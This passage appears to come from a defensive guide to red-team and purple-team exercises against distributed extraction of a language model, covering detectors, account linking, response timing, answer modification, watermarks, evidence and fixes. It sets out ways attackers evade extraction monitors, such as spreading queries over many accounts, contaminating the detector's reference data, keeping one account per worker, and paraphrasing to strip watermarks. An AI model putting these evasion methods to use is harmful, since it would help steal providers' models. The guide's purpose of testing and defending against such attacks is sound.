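During the exercise, the lead should pick ten queries from the red team's log, covering several accounts and routes, and ask the blue team to retrieve every record in the table for each query. The lead should also measure how long the records take to reach the detector. If a reseller delivers its logs once a day, an eight-hour alert target is unrealistic for that traffic, however good the detector is. If a record is missing, the lead should mark the detectors that depend on it as untested.

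### Limits and tests on one account

The easiest detector to run is a limit on each account, which raises an alert when the account sends more than a set number of queries. The red team can test it with one account just below the limit and another just above. Spreading a campaign across many accounts defeats such limits and can also defeat subtler tests on individual accounts. In Khilar's simulated campaigns, each account sent about as many queries as a typical user. A test on individual accounts caught these campaigns in at most 1% of weeks, while raising false alarms in 5.3% of ordinary weeks.

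Other detectors examine the sequence of queries from one account. The best known is PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It measures the distance from each query to the closest other query from that account, and raises an alert if these distances stop following the usual bell-shaped distribution. According to Liu and colleagues, PRADA detected every attack in its original tests without a false alarm.

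PRADA did not work on language models. When Liu and colleagues applied its original procedure to text, it raised alarms on 49.0% of attackers' query streams and 51.6% of ordinary users' streams, so an alarm was not evidence of an attack. SEAT, a later detector that looks for accounts with many similar pairs of queries, flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of ordinary users. A company that sells a language model should not rely on either detector's published results, though one that sells an image classifier could still try either detector.

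### Comparing a traffic window with ordinary traffic

The window test in the June 2026 detector study by Liu and colleagues needs no examples of attacks:

1. **Collect ordinary queries.** Engineers put them in a reference pool, leaving some out to count false alarms.
2. **Embed every query.** The study used a small, publicly available embedding model.
3. **Measure how much ordinary traffic varies.** The software draws two random batches from the reference pool, each the size of a traffic window, and calculates the difference between them. It does this 1,000 times.
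4. **Set the threshold.** The threshold is the 95th percentile of those 1,000 differences, so 95% of them fall below it.
5. **Score the incoming window.** The software compares the window with 20 ordinary batches and averages the results. If the average exceeds the threshold, it raises an alert.

The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a batch *X* of *m* queries and a batch *Y* of *n* queries, its square is estimated as:

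MMD² = [1 / *m*(*m* − 1)] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + [1 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − [2 / *mn*] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

The function *k* gives the similarity of two embeddings. It is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The first term is the average similarity of two different queries in *X*, and the second is the same average for *Y*. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a query in *X* and one in *Y*.

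Suppose pairs of queries from ordinary traffic have an average similarity of 0.30. If the incoming window is also ordinary, all three averages are about 0.30, and the result is about 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If the window instead contains variations of one prompt, its queries might have an average similarity of 0.50 with each other but only 0.25 with ordinary ones. The result is then 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30, which distinguishes the window from ordinary traffic.

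The measured false positive rate was 0.3% of ordinary windows, below the 5% one might expect from a threshold at the 95th percentile. This is probably because the researchers set the threshold using single comparisons but based each alert on an average of 20, and averages vary less. The false positive rate was 5.3% when they used one comparison per window and had already fallen to 0.3% when they used five.

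The next table gives the main results for windows of 1,500 queries, including results for two of the other detectors that the researchers adapted to windows. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query lies from the centre of ordinary traffic.

| Attack queries in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance | PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% detected | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
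| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |
| None (false positives) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |

These figures are averages over fourteen pairings of attack and ordinary queries, and detection rates varied widely between pairings. At 5% attack traffic, the MMD test flagged every window when the attacker wrapped reading-comprehension questions in a template, but only 4% of windows when the attacker used text derived from Wikipedia and the ordinary queries were reading-comprehension questions. A provider's own result will therefore probably differ from 59%, possibly by a lot.

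### Window size and clean reference data

Window size matters most when attack queries are a small share of the window. In a further test on five of the pairings, Liu and colleagues found that when attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, the detection rate was 1.2% with windows of 100 queries and 74.4% with windows of 1,500. The detection rate stayed close to 100% at every window size when at least half the queries were attack queries.

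Large windows take longer to fill. If 100 linked accounts each send six queries a day, a window of 1,500 queries fills in two and a half days, by which time the attacker has 1,500 answers. A window of 100 queries fills in four hours. A provider could therefore use small windows for accounts it already suspects of working together and large ones for general traffic.

The test also depends on a clean reference pool. When Liu and colleagues mixed 1% attack queries into the pool, detection at 5% attack traffic fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% attack queries in the pool, the detector flagged 62.7% of ordinary windows. The exercise itself can contaminate the pool, because the red team's queries will enter next month's reference data unless engineers remove them.

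A patient attacker can deliberately distort the detection threshold by expanding the attack slowly during the weeks used to set it. When Khilar simulated this, detection by the most robust monitor in the study fell from 98% to 32%. A red team should test this on recorded traffic to avoid corrupting the live detector, and engineers should keep an older copy of the reference data to compare with the current one.

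### Why MEA-Bench found much weaker detection

Liu and colleagues included the MMD test, PRADA and SEAT in their later benchmark, MEA-Bench. They tested each detector on SeqKD's pool questions and on QEDKS's templates and follow-ups.

| Attack | Detector | Attack windows detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | MMD | 0% | 0% |
| SeqKD | PRADA | 5% | 25% |
| SeqKD | SEAT | 5% | 0% |
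| QEDKS | MMD | 100% | 0% |
| QEDKS | PRADA | 0% | 25% |
| QEDKS | SEAT | 100% | 0% |

Each window held 50 queries. Each attack had 20 windows, so 5% is a single window. Only four ordinary windows were available for counting false alarms, so PRADA's 25% is also a single window. Four windows are far too few to judge the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags half of all ordinary windows would still flag none of the four about one time in sixteen.

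The detection rates are harder to dismiss. The MMD test detected every pure attack window in the detector study but none of the SeqKD windows in MEA-Bench. MEA-Bench used smaller windows and a different embedding model, but the test detected every QEDKS window under the same conditions. That embedding model had also done nearly as well as the default one in the detector study.

The choice of questions is a better explanation. In the detector study, the attack queries and the ordinary ones often came from visibly different sources, such as Wikipedia text and film reviews. Real chatbot prompts make up 80% of SeqKD's pool, or about 40 in a window of 50. Liu and colleagues do not say where the ordinary queries in MEA-Bench came from. If those were also mostly chatbot prompts, only about ten academic questions in each window set the attack apart from ordinary traffic.

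A larger window might have revealed those academic questions, since the MMD test reliably detected 25% attack traffic in windows of 1,500. But the attacker could leave those questions out and give up whatever the student model would have learned from them.

Khilar ran the same test on weeks of real chatbot conversations, which gives some idea of how it performs outside a benchmark. The test caught campaigns of generated maths questions in 60% of weeks, generated coding questions in 32%, and randomly chosen real prompts in 1%. It raised false alarms in 11.6% of ordinary weeks, although the threshold should have allowed only 1%.

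The false alarms probably reflect changes in ordinary traffic over time. The detector study took its reference and test queries from the same datasets, but users' interests shift from week to week. Khilar gives the example of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems. A provider should therefore count false alarms in later weeks than those it used to set the threshold.

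### Linking accounts

If the detector does not link the accounts in a large campaign, each one can look like a small part of everyone else's traffic. The easiest way to link them is through the payment, network and client details in the table of records. The text of their requests can also link them. Khilar notes that Anthropic connected the accounts in its largest reported campaign because they all used one fixed prompt.

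A careful attacker will vary these details. Anthropic says that Moonshot used several types of account, which made its activity harder to recognise as one operation. The provider can instead look for accounts that ask about similar topics. Khilar's most robust monitor finds groups of accounts whose topics differ from recent traffic in the same way. It gives each account equal weight, so mixing natural questions into every account's traffic helps the attacker less than it does against other detectors.

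Khilar tested this monitor on 17 weeks of conversations not used in its design. It caught undisguised maths campaigns every week, and between 50% and 57% of those in which half the questions were natural. False alarms occurred in 1.9% of cases. However, the campaign's accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts examined, which made detection easier. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector in the study combined a low false alarm rate with useful detection. A large provider will usually face a much smaller share than that, unless it can first narrow down the accounts by other means.

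Timing can link accounts even when the text of their requests does not. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) starts from how campaign software usually works. A few worker programs share a long list of accounts, and each worker sends a request, waits for the full answer and then sends another, often from a different account. With eight workers and 40 accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one falls quiet another soon starts, so the accounts take turns in a way that 40 unrelated customers would not.

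The occupancy ratio measures this:

*R* = Var(*N*) / Σ Var(*X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account *i* at a given moment, and *N* is the total for the group. Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. *R* is about 1 if the accounts are independent, and lower if they take turns, because their fluctuations then partly cancel. With eight workers that are always busy, *N* would never change and *R* would be zero.

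Khilar found timing most useful after another detector had identified part of a campaign. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the timing method ranked the rest within 20 minutes. For several common kinds of campaign software, a random campaign account ranked above a random unrelated one in 92% to 100% of comparisons. The tests covered a live system with 742 API keys and a record of real traffic with up to 3,069 accounts. When Khilar inserted campaigns into the real traffic and searched it without any known accounts, the search did not find them.

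An attacker can evade this method by giving each worker its own account and never switching. This does not slow collection if the provider's limits are loose. If limits are tight and the attacker can run few requests at once, it cuts the collection rate to between 55% and 61% of what it would otherwise be. Honest customers can also trigger the method, because a company that spreads one queue of work over several of its own keys produces the same pattern. Timing can show that accounts share software, but an analyst still has to find out why they do.

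The provider can gather more evidence that two accounts are linked by delaying the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second. If requests on one account arrive late only after answers on the other are delayed, the same worker is probably using both. Since the delays also affect honest customers, the sponsor should approve this test first.

A purple team exercise can test how well the blue team links the attacker's accounts to each other. The lead gives the blue team 20 of the red team's 100 accounts and asks it to name the 80 other accounts most likely to be part of the attack. If 60 of those 80 are correct, the blue team has found three-quarters of the remaining accounts. The red team should do one run in which the workers rotate through the accounts and another in which each worker keeps its own. To check whether the method also flags honest customers, another team in the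 company can run a normal job across several keys at the same time.

### How many alerts are real

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 windows a day, and five of them contain 5% attack traffic. Using the MMD results from the detector study:

- 9,995 ordinary windows × 0.3% = about 30 false alarms
- 5 attack windows × 59.0% = about 3 true alarms

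Only 3 of the 33 alerts, or about 9%, are real. More generally, if *p* is the share of windows that contain an attack, the share of alerts that are real is:

*p* × TPR / [*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR]

During an exercise, the share of windows that contain attack traffic (*p*) is unusually high because the red team is attacking. If *p* is one half in a replay, more than 99% of the alerts will be real, and managers may expect the same in normal operation. The lead should report the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) separately, and use a realistic *p* to calculate what share of alerts would be real.

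Thirty false alarms a day is 210 a week, seven times the limit in the sample criteria sheet. To meet that limit with 10,000 windows a day, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.04%. The published rate of 0.3% is not precise enough to show whether the MMD test could do this, because it corresponds to about six alarms in 2,100 ordinary windows, many of which shared queries.

As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent windows produce no false alarms, the false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.04% would therefore take around 7,500 independent windows without a false alarm. Khilar had no false alarms in 960 windows, but these came from just 24 weeks and were not all independent, so the study's upper bound on the rate is about 12%.

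The same caution applies to providers' own figures. Khilar quotes one provider as saying that its classifiers ban distillation accounts with a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is a share of all honest accounts, a provider with a million honest accounts could wrongly flag up to 1,000.

Making the detector more sensitive can waste a lot of analysts' time. In the detector study, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5% attack traffic from 74.4% to 83.6% in five of the pairings. False positives rose from 0% to 1.6%. In the example above, this would add about 160 false alarms a day and one true alarm every two days.

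Requiring two alerts in a row instead reduces both false alarms and detection. If the results of successive windows were independent, the false positive rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.0009%, or about one false alarm every eleven days, and detection would fall from 59% to 35%. In practice, a customer with an unusual workload may trigger alerts in both windows, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller. The blue team can measure the actual reduction on recorded traffic before changing anything.

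The example also assumes that the provider forms its windows well, grouping queries by reseller, topic or linked accounts so that the attack queries fall together. The provider handles 15 million queries a day in windows of 1,500, and the five attack windows contain 375 attack queries in total. If those 375 were scattered at random through the day's traffic, attack queries would make up nowhere near 5% of any window.

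Some alerts during a run will be unrelated to the red team. Khilar counts a detection in the final tests only if the detector fires on a window that includes the campaign and doesn't fire on the same window without it. A blue team can do the same by removing the red team's queries and scoring the window again. If the alert remains, something other than the red team caused it.

### Sorting a missed attack

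When no analyst notices an attack, the lead should find out which step of detection failed. The ECB's general list of failures treats all activity that was logged but not recognised as one problem. For extraction, it helps to distinguish a missing rule from a threshold that is too high, because a missing rule calls for a new detector, while a high threshold may need only a new setting.

| Cause of the miss | What the lead finds | How to confirm it |
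|---|---|---|
| No data | Queries or necessary details are missing from the provider's records | Look up the request numbers in the red team's log |
| Data but no rule | The records are complete, but no detector judged the queries in a way that could reveal the attack | Group the test accounts by hand and run the existing detectors on them |
| Rule set too high | A detector scored the right window, but the score was below the threshold | Compare the score with those of ordinary windows |
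| Alert nobody read | The system raised an alert, but no analyst opened it | Check the alert queue and the times at which analysts opened cases |

The lead should check whether an analyst opened the alert and wrongly dismissed it. If so, detection worked and the failure was in the response.

When an attack window scores below the threshold, lowering the threshold is a good fix only if few ordinary windows scored higher than the attack. If two of 10,000 ordinary windows scored higher, lowering the threshold enough to catch the attack would add about two false alarms for every 10,000 windows, which the analysts could probably handle. If 3,000 scored higher, no sensible threshold would catch the attack. The lead should then record the miss as "data but no rule", because the provider needs a different kind of detector.

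One missed attack can have several causes. Suppose the red team sends ten queries from each of 100 accounts, 40 of which go through a reseller, and nobody reacts. The provider's logs contain all 1,000 queries but show the 40 reseller accounts as one customer, so they can't be separated. The records for the other 60 accounts are complete, but the detector checked each account's ten queries alone. When engineers replay these 600 queries in one window, the detector raises an alert, but it goes to a mailbox that nobody opens at weekends. The lead should record all three problems, because if engineers fix only the grouping, weekend alerts will still go unread.

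## Testing the response to an alert

After an alert, someone has to decide whether it is genuine, find the other accounts involved and stop them from getting answers. Any of these steps can fail even when the detector works, so the exercise should follow at least one alert until the red team stops receiving answers it can use.

### From the alert to the last answer

The steps below adapt ordinary incident response, and the approvals follow the roles suggested earlier.

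| Step | What to time | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | From the alert until an analyst opens it, then until the analyst decides whether to investigate | The analyst on duty |
| Linking accounts | From that decision to a list of related accounts | The account abuse team, with access to prompts cleared beforehand by legal and privacy staff |
| Decision | From the list to an approved action, including time spent looking for the approver | The account abuse team, or a named senior manager if the customer might be a hospital |
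| Action | From approval until the action takes effect on each route | API engineers for the provider's own service, the reseller for its platform |
| Check | From the action to the last answer the red team receives | The exercise lead, who compares the blue team's conclusion with the red team's log |

Suppose a detector raises an alert at 14:00 about a batch of similar maths questions. An analyst opens it at 14:25, reads 30 of the queries, confirms that none of the accounts has permission to distil the model, and starts an investigation at 14:45. By 15:30 the account abuse team has linked 58 accounts, 12 of them at a reseller. The duty manager is in a meeting and doesn't approve closing them until 16:20. The 46 accounts held directly with the provider stop receiving answers at 16:30, but the reseller's 12 keep receiving them until 18:10.

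If the limit is three hours, the provider met it on its own service but missed it by 70 minutes at the reseller, where the response took 250 minutes. The reseller took 110 of those minutes and waiting for the manager took another 50, so training analysts to read alerts faster would be a poor use of money here.

Actions that are easy to undo should be the easiest to approve. At 333 answers an hour, the rate of the spike OpenAI reported, an attacker would collect about 1,000 answers during a three-hour investigation. Automatically slowing the suspected accounts to a tenth of their speed would reduce that to about 100, and an analyst could lift the limit in minutes if the alert turned out to be false.

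The harder decision is whether to close the first accounts at once or wait until the blue team has found more. Suppose 100 equally busy accounts collect those 333 answers an hour, and the blue team knows 60 of them now and would know 90 after two more hours. Over the next 30 hours, the attacker would collect about 1,200 answers if the blue team closed 60 accounts now and 30 two hours later, or 1,600 if it closed all 90 after two hours. But the early closures may warn the attacker. If the attacker then changes the prompts and the blue team never finds the other 30 accounts, the total rises to about 4,000. The teams can test both options, with the red team choosing its reaction each time from the agreed list of changes.

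Before the lead opens the red team's log, the blue team should write down when it thinks extraction stopped and why. Quiet traffic may mean that the attacker has collected enough, paused for the night or moved to a route that nobody is watching. In the example, a blue team that declared the attack over at 16:30 would have been 100 minutes too early.

### Comparing the possible actions

Researchers have measured the effects of withholding detail and modifying answers. The rest of this table follows from how each action works.

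| Action | Effect on the attacker | Harm to a wrongly suspected customer | Red team test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the accounts | Fewer answers an hour, until the attacker adds accounts | Delays and unfinished jobs | Keep sending at the old rate, then spread the queries over more accounts |
| Check identities | Stops accounts whose details don't hold up, but not a plausible front company | Lost time, private documents handed over, and exclusion for those who can't comply | Apply with consistent and inconsistent test identities |
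| Close the accounts | Stops their supply, until replacements take over | Complete loss of service | Keep sending from every closed account, then use reserves |
| Withhold detail | Less to learn from each answer, depending on the skill | No explanations, and no way to check the working | Ask for the missing detail in other ways, then train a student model |
| Modify answers | Poorer training data, if the change works and the attacker doesn't notice | Worse answers, possibly without warning | Compare answers with those from an unaffected account, then train a student model |
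| Warn other providers | May close the attacker's other routes | Possible loss of service from several companies | Give the warning to a colleague playing another provider, with logs to search |

A few colleagues should go through the identity checks as honest customers, since a three-day check is almost the same as a suspension for them. When the blue team closes accounts, the red team should also check whether open sessions and queued batch jobs still run, because closing an account may not cancel them.

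A warning to other providers has to contain something they can search for. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists network addresses, domains, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns. Any of these can also point to honest users, for example when everyone at a university shares one address, so the warning should state how confident the sending provider is. In the exercise, the lead can later send a correction and see whether the colleague lifts the restriction.

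Providers have less to build on for sharing a warning with other laboratories than for the other actions. The large Western laboratories pledged earlier in 2026 to work together against distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for sharing this information, and that the US agencies calling for one did not specify who would convene it or what legal protection participants would have. The exercise can show a provider, before a real attack, whether its lawyers would release the warning at all.

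### Replacement accounts and resellers

Anthropic describes proxy networks that replace each banned account with a new one, so a test of account closure is incomplete until the red team has tried to regain access with a new account.

The lead should prepare two groups of reserve accounts. The first group shares a payment card or network address with the original accounts, and the second shares only the questions it will ask. If the blue team finds only the first group, it is relying on evidence that a careful attacker would remove. Some accounts in each group should have several weeks of harmless use, so that extra checks on new customers won't catch them.

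After the closure, the red team sends the same questions from the reserves and then reworded ones. The lead records how soon the first replacement receives an answer, how long the blue team takes to find it, and how many answers the red team collects in between.

In the next run, the red team moves to a copy of the model hosted by a reseller that has agreed to take part. The blue team needs to find out whether the reseller can identify the customer behind the requests, and who at the reseller can cut that customer off. If the reseller passes on all its traffic under one customer number, the provider may have to block all the reseller's customers to stop the red team. The red team should also check whether any response modification works on the reseller's copy.

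Closing accounts does little against an attacker who buys other people's conversations, because those come from legitimate accounts, as Tom's Hardware notes. The blue team can at least discuss how it would approach the seller.

### How well modified answers work

In *DistillGuard*, published in March 2026, Jiang compared nine versions of four defences: rewording answers, inserting deliberate errors, shortening answers and removing the step-by-step working. The target, Qwen3-14B, answered 3,000 maths questions, 3,000 programming questions and 4,000 open-ended questions. Jiang applied each defence to the same stored answers and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each result. The trained models were then tested on 500 maths problems, 164 programming problems and 80 conversations that another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded out of ten.

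This table shows the strongest version of each defence and the milder length limit. Customer loss is the percentage by which the defence lowered the target's own score.

| Defence | Student: maths | Student: programming | Student: conversation | Customer loss: maths | Customer loss: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – | – |
| Strong rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% | 11.7% |
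| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% | 1.2% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 83.9% | 7.4% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13.0% | 0% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 4.1% | 0% |

Rewording gave no protection. The student's slightly higher maths score is probably due to chance, since a test of 500 problems has a standard error of about two points at this level. Rewording also sometimes broke the code that customers received. Deliberate errors were an even worse trade-off in maths, reducing the target's accuracy for customers by nearly a quarter and the student's score by about one point.

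Removing the working was the only change with a large effect on the student, but it also cut the target's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. This drop is strange, because the defence removed the working only after the target had reached its answers. The software may have removed or garbled many of the final answers too, or the scoring may have failed to recognise them. If the software did damage the answers, the student learned partly from those damaged answers, and a cleaner removal might do less harm to customers but also give less protection.

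The study also doesn't report the student's score before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already a capable model and may have gained little from the 10,000 answers, which would leave little gain for a defence to prevent. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence against the defences than they first appear. The target and student also came from the same family of models, which may make distillation easier. Before training the student, a red team repeating the experiment should test it and check that the modified answers are still correct.

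In MEA-Bench, Liu and colleagues tested three methods designed to hinder training, using a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters as the target and one with 7 billion as the student. With 1,000 queries, antidistillation sampling weakened the QEDKS attack but had little effect on SeqKD or SODA. DOGe, which also generates answers that are hard to learn from, had similarly mixed results. Trace Rewriting, which rewrites each complete answer before release, reduced the students' performance more consistently, but only modestly.

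Trace Rewriting uses an instruction optimised to hinder training, which may be why it did better than the ordinary rewording tested in *DistillGuard*, although the two experiments also used different models and numbers of queries. An exercise should test any modification against at least SeqKD and QEDKS. A provider that tested antidistillation sampling only against QEDKS would wrongly think it also worked against SeqKD, which is the simpler and more likely attack.

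### Traceable signals and rewritten answers

Liu and colleagues also tested three ways of planting a traceable signal in the answers, and none worked reliably across attacks. GINSEW's signal was clearest in student models from the QEDKS attack, while ADFP often left no signal. With Radioactivity, students trained on marked answers sometimes got a lower detection score than those trained on unmarked ones.

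The researchers also paraphrased the marked answers, or translated them into French and back, before training SeqKD students on them. Both methods weakened Radioactivity's signal. The test was inconclusive for the other two signals, which had not clearly reached the students. Both methods also made the students less faithful to the target, and translation reduced their accuracy more than paraphrasing did. An attacker who wants a useful model and doesn't care whether it sounds like the target may accept the loss of fidelity.

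The red team can test a signal by giving the blue team a set of unlabelled student models. Some should have trained on marked answers, others on unmarked ones, and a few should have no connection with the target. The blue team then identifies the copies. The lead should count wrong accusations as well as correct identifications, because publicly accusing an unrelated company could harm the provider more than missing a copy.

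### Changing answers without telling the customer

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate steps, one of which is to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Help Net Security reports that the options against a suspected campaign are to limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct conclusions by different routes, make the style inconsistent, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling the user. Once the provider has confirmed malicious activity, it can alter answers without notice. It should still tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when it changes the model they are using.

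Some of these options resemble the rewording that failed in *DistillGuard*. An attacker can still train on a correct answer written in an unusual style. Switching the account to a weaker model looks more promising, since the attacker can then collect only that model's outputs, but neither *DistillGuard* nor MEA-Bench tested it. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs, but *DistillGuard* describes the necessary noise as impractically large for generated text.

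The argument for secrecy, as SecureWorld explains, is that an attacker who learns of the change will work around it. An attacker who doesn't notice keeps paying for poorer data through accounts the blue team can watch. A customer suspected by mistake also keeps some service, which they would lose if their account were suspended.

Attackers may eventually notice that their answers are being altered. According to the agencies, the companies they accuse already check answer quality for signs of tampering, and the published advice gives them another reason to do so. The red team can measure how long detection takes by sending questions with known answers from several accounts, only some of which receive altered answers, and counting the queries it needs to identify those accounts. The person comparing the answers shouldn't know in advance which accounts they are. If 50 queries are enough, the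 provider has deceived its customers to gain very little time.

Deception is a problem because customers are paying for a particular model and believe they are getting it. A provider would be more honest if its terms warned of possible changes to suspected accounts and it only left out detail, never inserting errors. But customers still couldn't tell whether the warning applied to them, and SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are receiving worse answers.

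False suspicion makes this more serious. The Next Web objects that providers would be degrading the service of people they have proved nothing against, and that an ordinary customer caught by mistake would have no way to know. In the earlier example of a detector checking 10,000 windows a day, about 30 of the 33 alerts were false, so altering answers after every alert would affect ten ordinary windows for each real attack. Human review before any change would remove many of these errors, but the rest would be hard to find. Suspended customers complain, which tells the provider about its mistake, while customers who get slightly worse answers may conclude that the model isn't very good.

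Researchers are particularly exposed to false alerts because they often send thousands of similar test questions. If a provider secretly moved a researcher's account to a weaker model, the researcher could publish wrong results about the original model's accuracy or safety, and others might rely on them. Telling researchers about the change solves this only if the provider knows who they are. Some may deliberately use ordinary accounts to see what ordinary customers get, and an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Providers could partly address the problem by letting verified researchers submit their request numbers before publication to learn whether any answers were altered.

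On this evidence, a provider shouldn't covertly change answers because of an alert alone. Once a person has confirmed that the accounts belong to a campaign, it is easier to defend changing answers for a short time while the blue team looks for the campaign's other accounts. The change should end automatically unless somebody renews it, and a reviewer from another team should check a sample of the affected accounts. In the exercise, colleagues can play an evaluator running a public benchmark and a hospital with a heavy workload, so the lead can see whether either receives altered answers and whether the evaluator gets the promised notice.

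### Evidence and the unsettled law

Months may pass before the provider decides to sue, and routine deletion could by then have removed the logs. When it confirms an attack, the blue team should preserve:

- the full queries and answers, with times and request numbers;
- both versions of any answer the provider modified;
- the account's sign-up details and the terms its user accepted;
- the evidence linking it to other accounts, including the detector's version and score;
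- who approved each action and why; and
- a record of everyone who has handled the files, with checksums to reveal later changes.

The lead can test evidence collection by choosing one red team account and asking the blue team for the account's complete file within a day. A lawyer who took no part in the exercise then checks whether the file proves what the user agreed to and what they did. The blue team should label the file as exercise material and keep it apart from real cases. Legal and privacy staff should set a deletion date, particularly if the file contains other customers' prompts.

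Logs will usually be better evidence than a signal found in a suspect model. Liu and colleagues note that other research has found that people can falsely claim ownership of a model or reproduce the evidence used to support such claims. But logs show only what the accounts did, so the provider still has to prove who controlled them and, if it wants compensation for a copied model, that somebody trained the model on the answers those accounts received.

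Distillation is common in legitimate research and business, so a court would have to decide what made a particular case unlawful. The most straightforward claim is breach of the provider's terms, and the agencies accuse the Chinese companies of violating such terms. That claim is less useful against someone who bought transcripts and never accepted the terms, or against a foreign company that ignores the judgment. A copyright claim is doubtful because copyright doesn't protect a model's abilities as such, and US law requires a human author, which many of a model's answers may lack. For claims based on trade secrets or unauthorised computer access, a court would have to decide whether a paying customer can steal, or improperly access, what the provider was selling.

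CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that AI companies also face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their own training data. If a company defends training on other people's work in one of those cases and then sues over model extraction, the defendant may repeat its arguments. The resemblance is awkward, although the legal questions are different because an author whose book ended up in a training set had usually not signed a contract with the AI company.

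The US government may act without waiting for the courts. The broadcaster KEYT reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms whose covert, industrial-scale distillation crosses "the line into IP theft". An article on the law and policy site Just Security argues for government action because companies' technical defences have not changed the incentives and will not deter Chinese laboratories. A provider could supply evidence for such action but would not control the outcome.

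Before the exercise, the company's lawyer should list the claims the company might bring and what each would require, because the law could develop in several directions. For example, a contract claim needs the accepted terms, while a fraud claim needs the false statements the user made when signing up. If the company overwrites old sign-up details whenever a customer edits them, the test file will lack those statements, and engineers can start keeping them before a real case depends on them.

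## Turning gaps into engineering work and retesting

An exercise improves the defences only if somebody fixes each gap and the red team then fails when it repeats the attacks that worked. SCYTHE says most teams write a report and file it away, and version 4 of its framework adds a template for handing findings to the engineers who write detection rules. In an extraction exercise, many of the fixes have to be made by other people, such as the lawyer who negotiates with resellers, so each finding has to make sense to someone who wasn't at the exercise.

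### What a finding contains

A weak finding might read:

> Detection of distributed extraction through resellers is inadequate. Severity: high. The security team should improve its monitoring as soon as possible.

The security team could buy another detector even if the real problem is a missing log field, and nobody could tell whether it had helped. The improved version below covers one problem from the earlier example of a missed attack, in which 40 of the red team's 100 accounts went through a reseller. The details are invented.

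| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour tested | On Saturday 14 November, from 09:00 to 17:00, the red team sent 400 variations of one maths prompt through a reseller, ten from each of 40 accounts |
| Expected defence | The detector groups the 40 accounts into one window and raises an alert within eight hours |
| What happened | The model answered all 400 queries, and no alert followed |
| Evidence | The 400 request numbers, the provider's matching records and the detector's score for the reseller's traffic |
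| Cause | The reseller sends a customer number with each request, but the API discards it, so the detector sees a single customer. When an engineer grouped the 400 queries by hand, the detector raised an alert |
| Owner | Jan Novak, API engineering |
| Deadline | Friday 11 December |
| Closing test | On a Saturday, the red team repeats the attack from 40 new accounts, then sends 400 queries with wording that Novak has not seen. The finding closes if the logs separate all the accounts, both runs raise an alert within eight hours, and a week of the reseller's ordinary traffic adds no more than two false alerts |

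Establishing the cause usually takes the most work, and the entry should state how somebody confirmed it. Each finding should have one cause and one owner, although the owner may need help from other teams. In this example, Novak has to persuade a detection engineer to use the new field. The unread weekend mailbox needs its own finding, or the team may close the matter once the logs are fixed.

The lead should write the closing test before the repair starts, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a test that the repair will pass. A score can also record partial progress, as on SCYTHE's scale, which runs from 0 (no visibility) to 5 (an automated, tuned response). Once the logs record the 40 accounts separately, the score can rise even if no rule uses that information yet, but the closing test would still fail.

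### Which gaps to fix first

Labels such as "high" and "medium" don't help much when a team has six "high" findings and two engineers. One way to rank them is by the exposure that each repair would prevent per day of work:

*P* = (*E*₀ − *E*₁) / *w*

*E*₀ is the exposure with the gap, *E*₁ is the expected exposure after the repair, and *w* is the number of working days. This is a proposal rather than established practice, and *E*₁ is an estimate until the retest.

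In the earlier example based on OpenAI's spike, the alert came after 12 hours and the suspensions six hours later, and the attacker collected about 8,000 answers. Suppose that all the accounts that escaped suspension came through the reseller, and that engineers estimate the work as follows:

| Repair | Answers prevented | Working days | Answers prevented per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let duty staff suspend accounts, which cuts the response from six hours to three | 800 | 0.5 | 1,600 |
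| Store the reseller's customer number and use it to close the surviving accounts with the others | 2,000 | 4 | 500 |
| Build a detector that raises the alert after six hours | 1,600 | 20 | 80 |

The lead should recalculate the ranking after each repair. Once no accounts survive the suspensions, a faster detector would prevent 2,000 answers instead of 1,600, because the attacker would then get no answers during the hours it saves. The first two repairs together reduce exposure to about 5,000 answers, which is still above the limit of 4,000 in the sample criteria sheet. This provider therefore needs the faster detector too, but it can get more than half of the total improvement in the first week.

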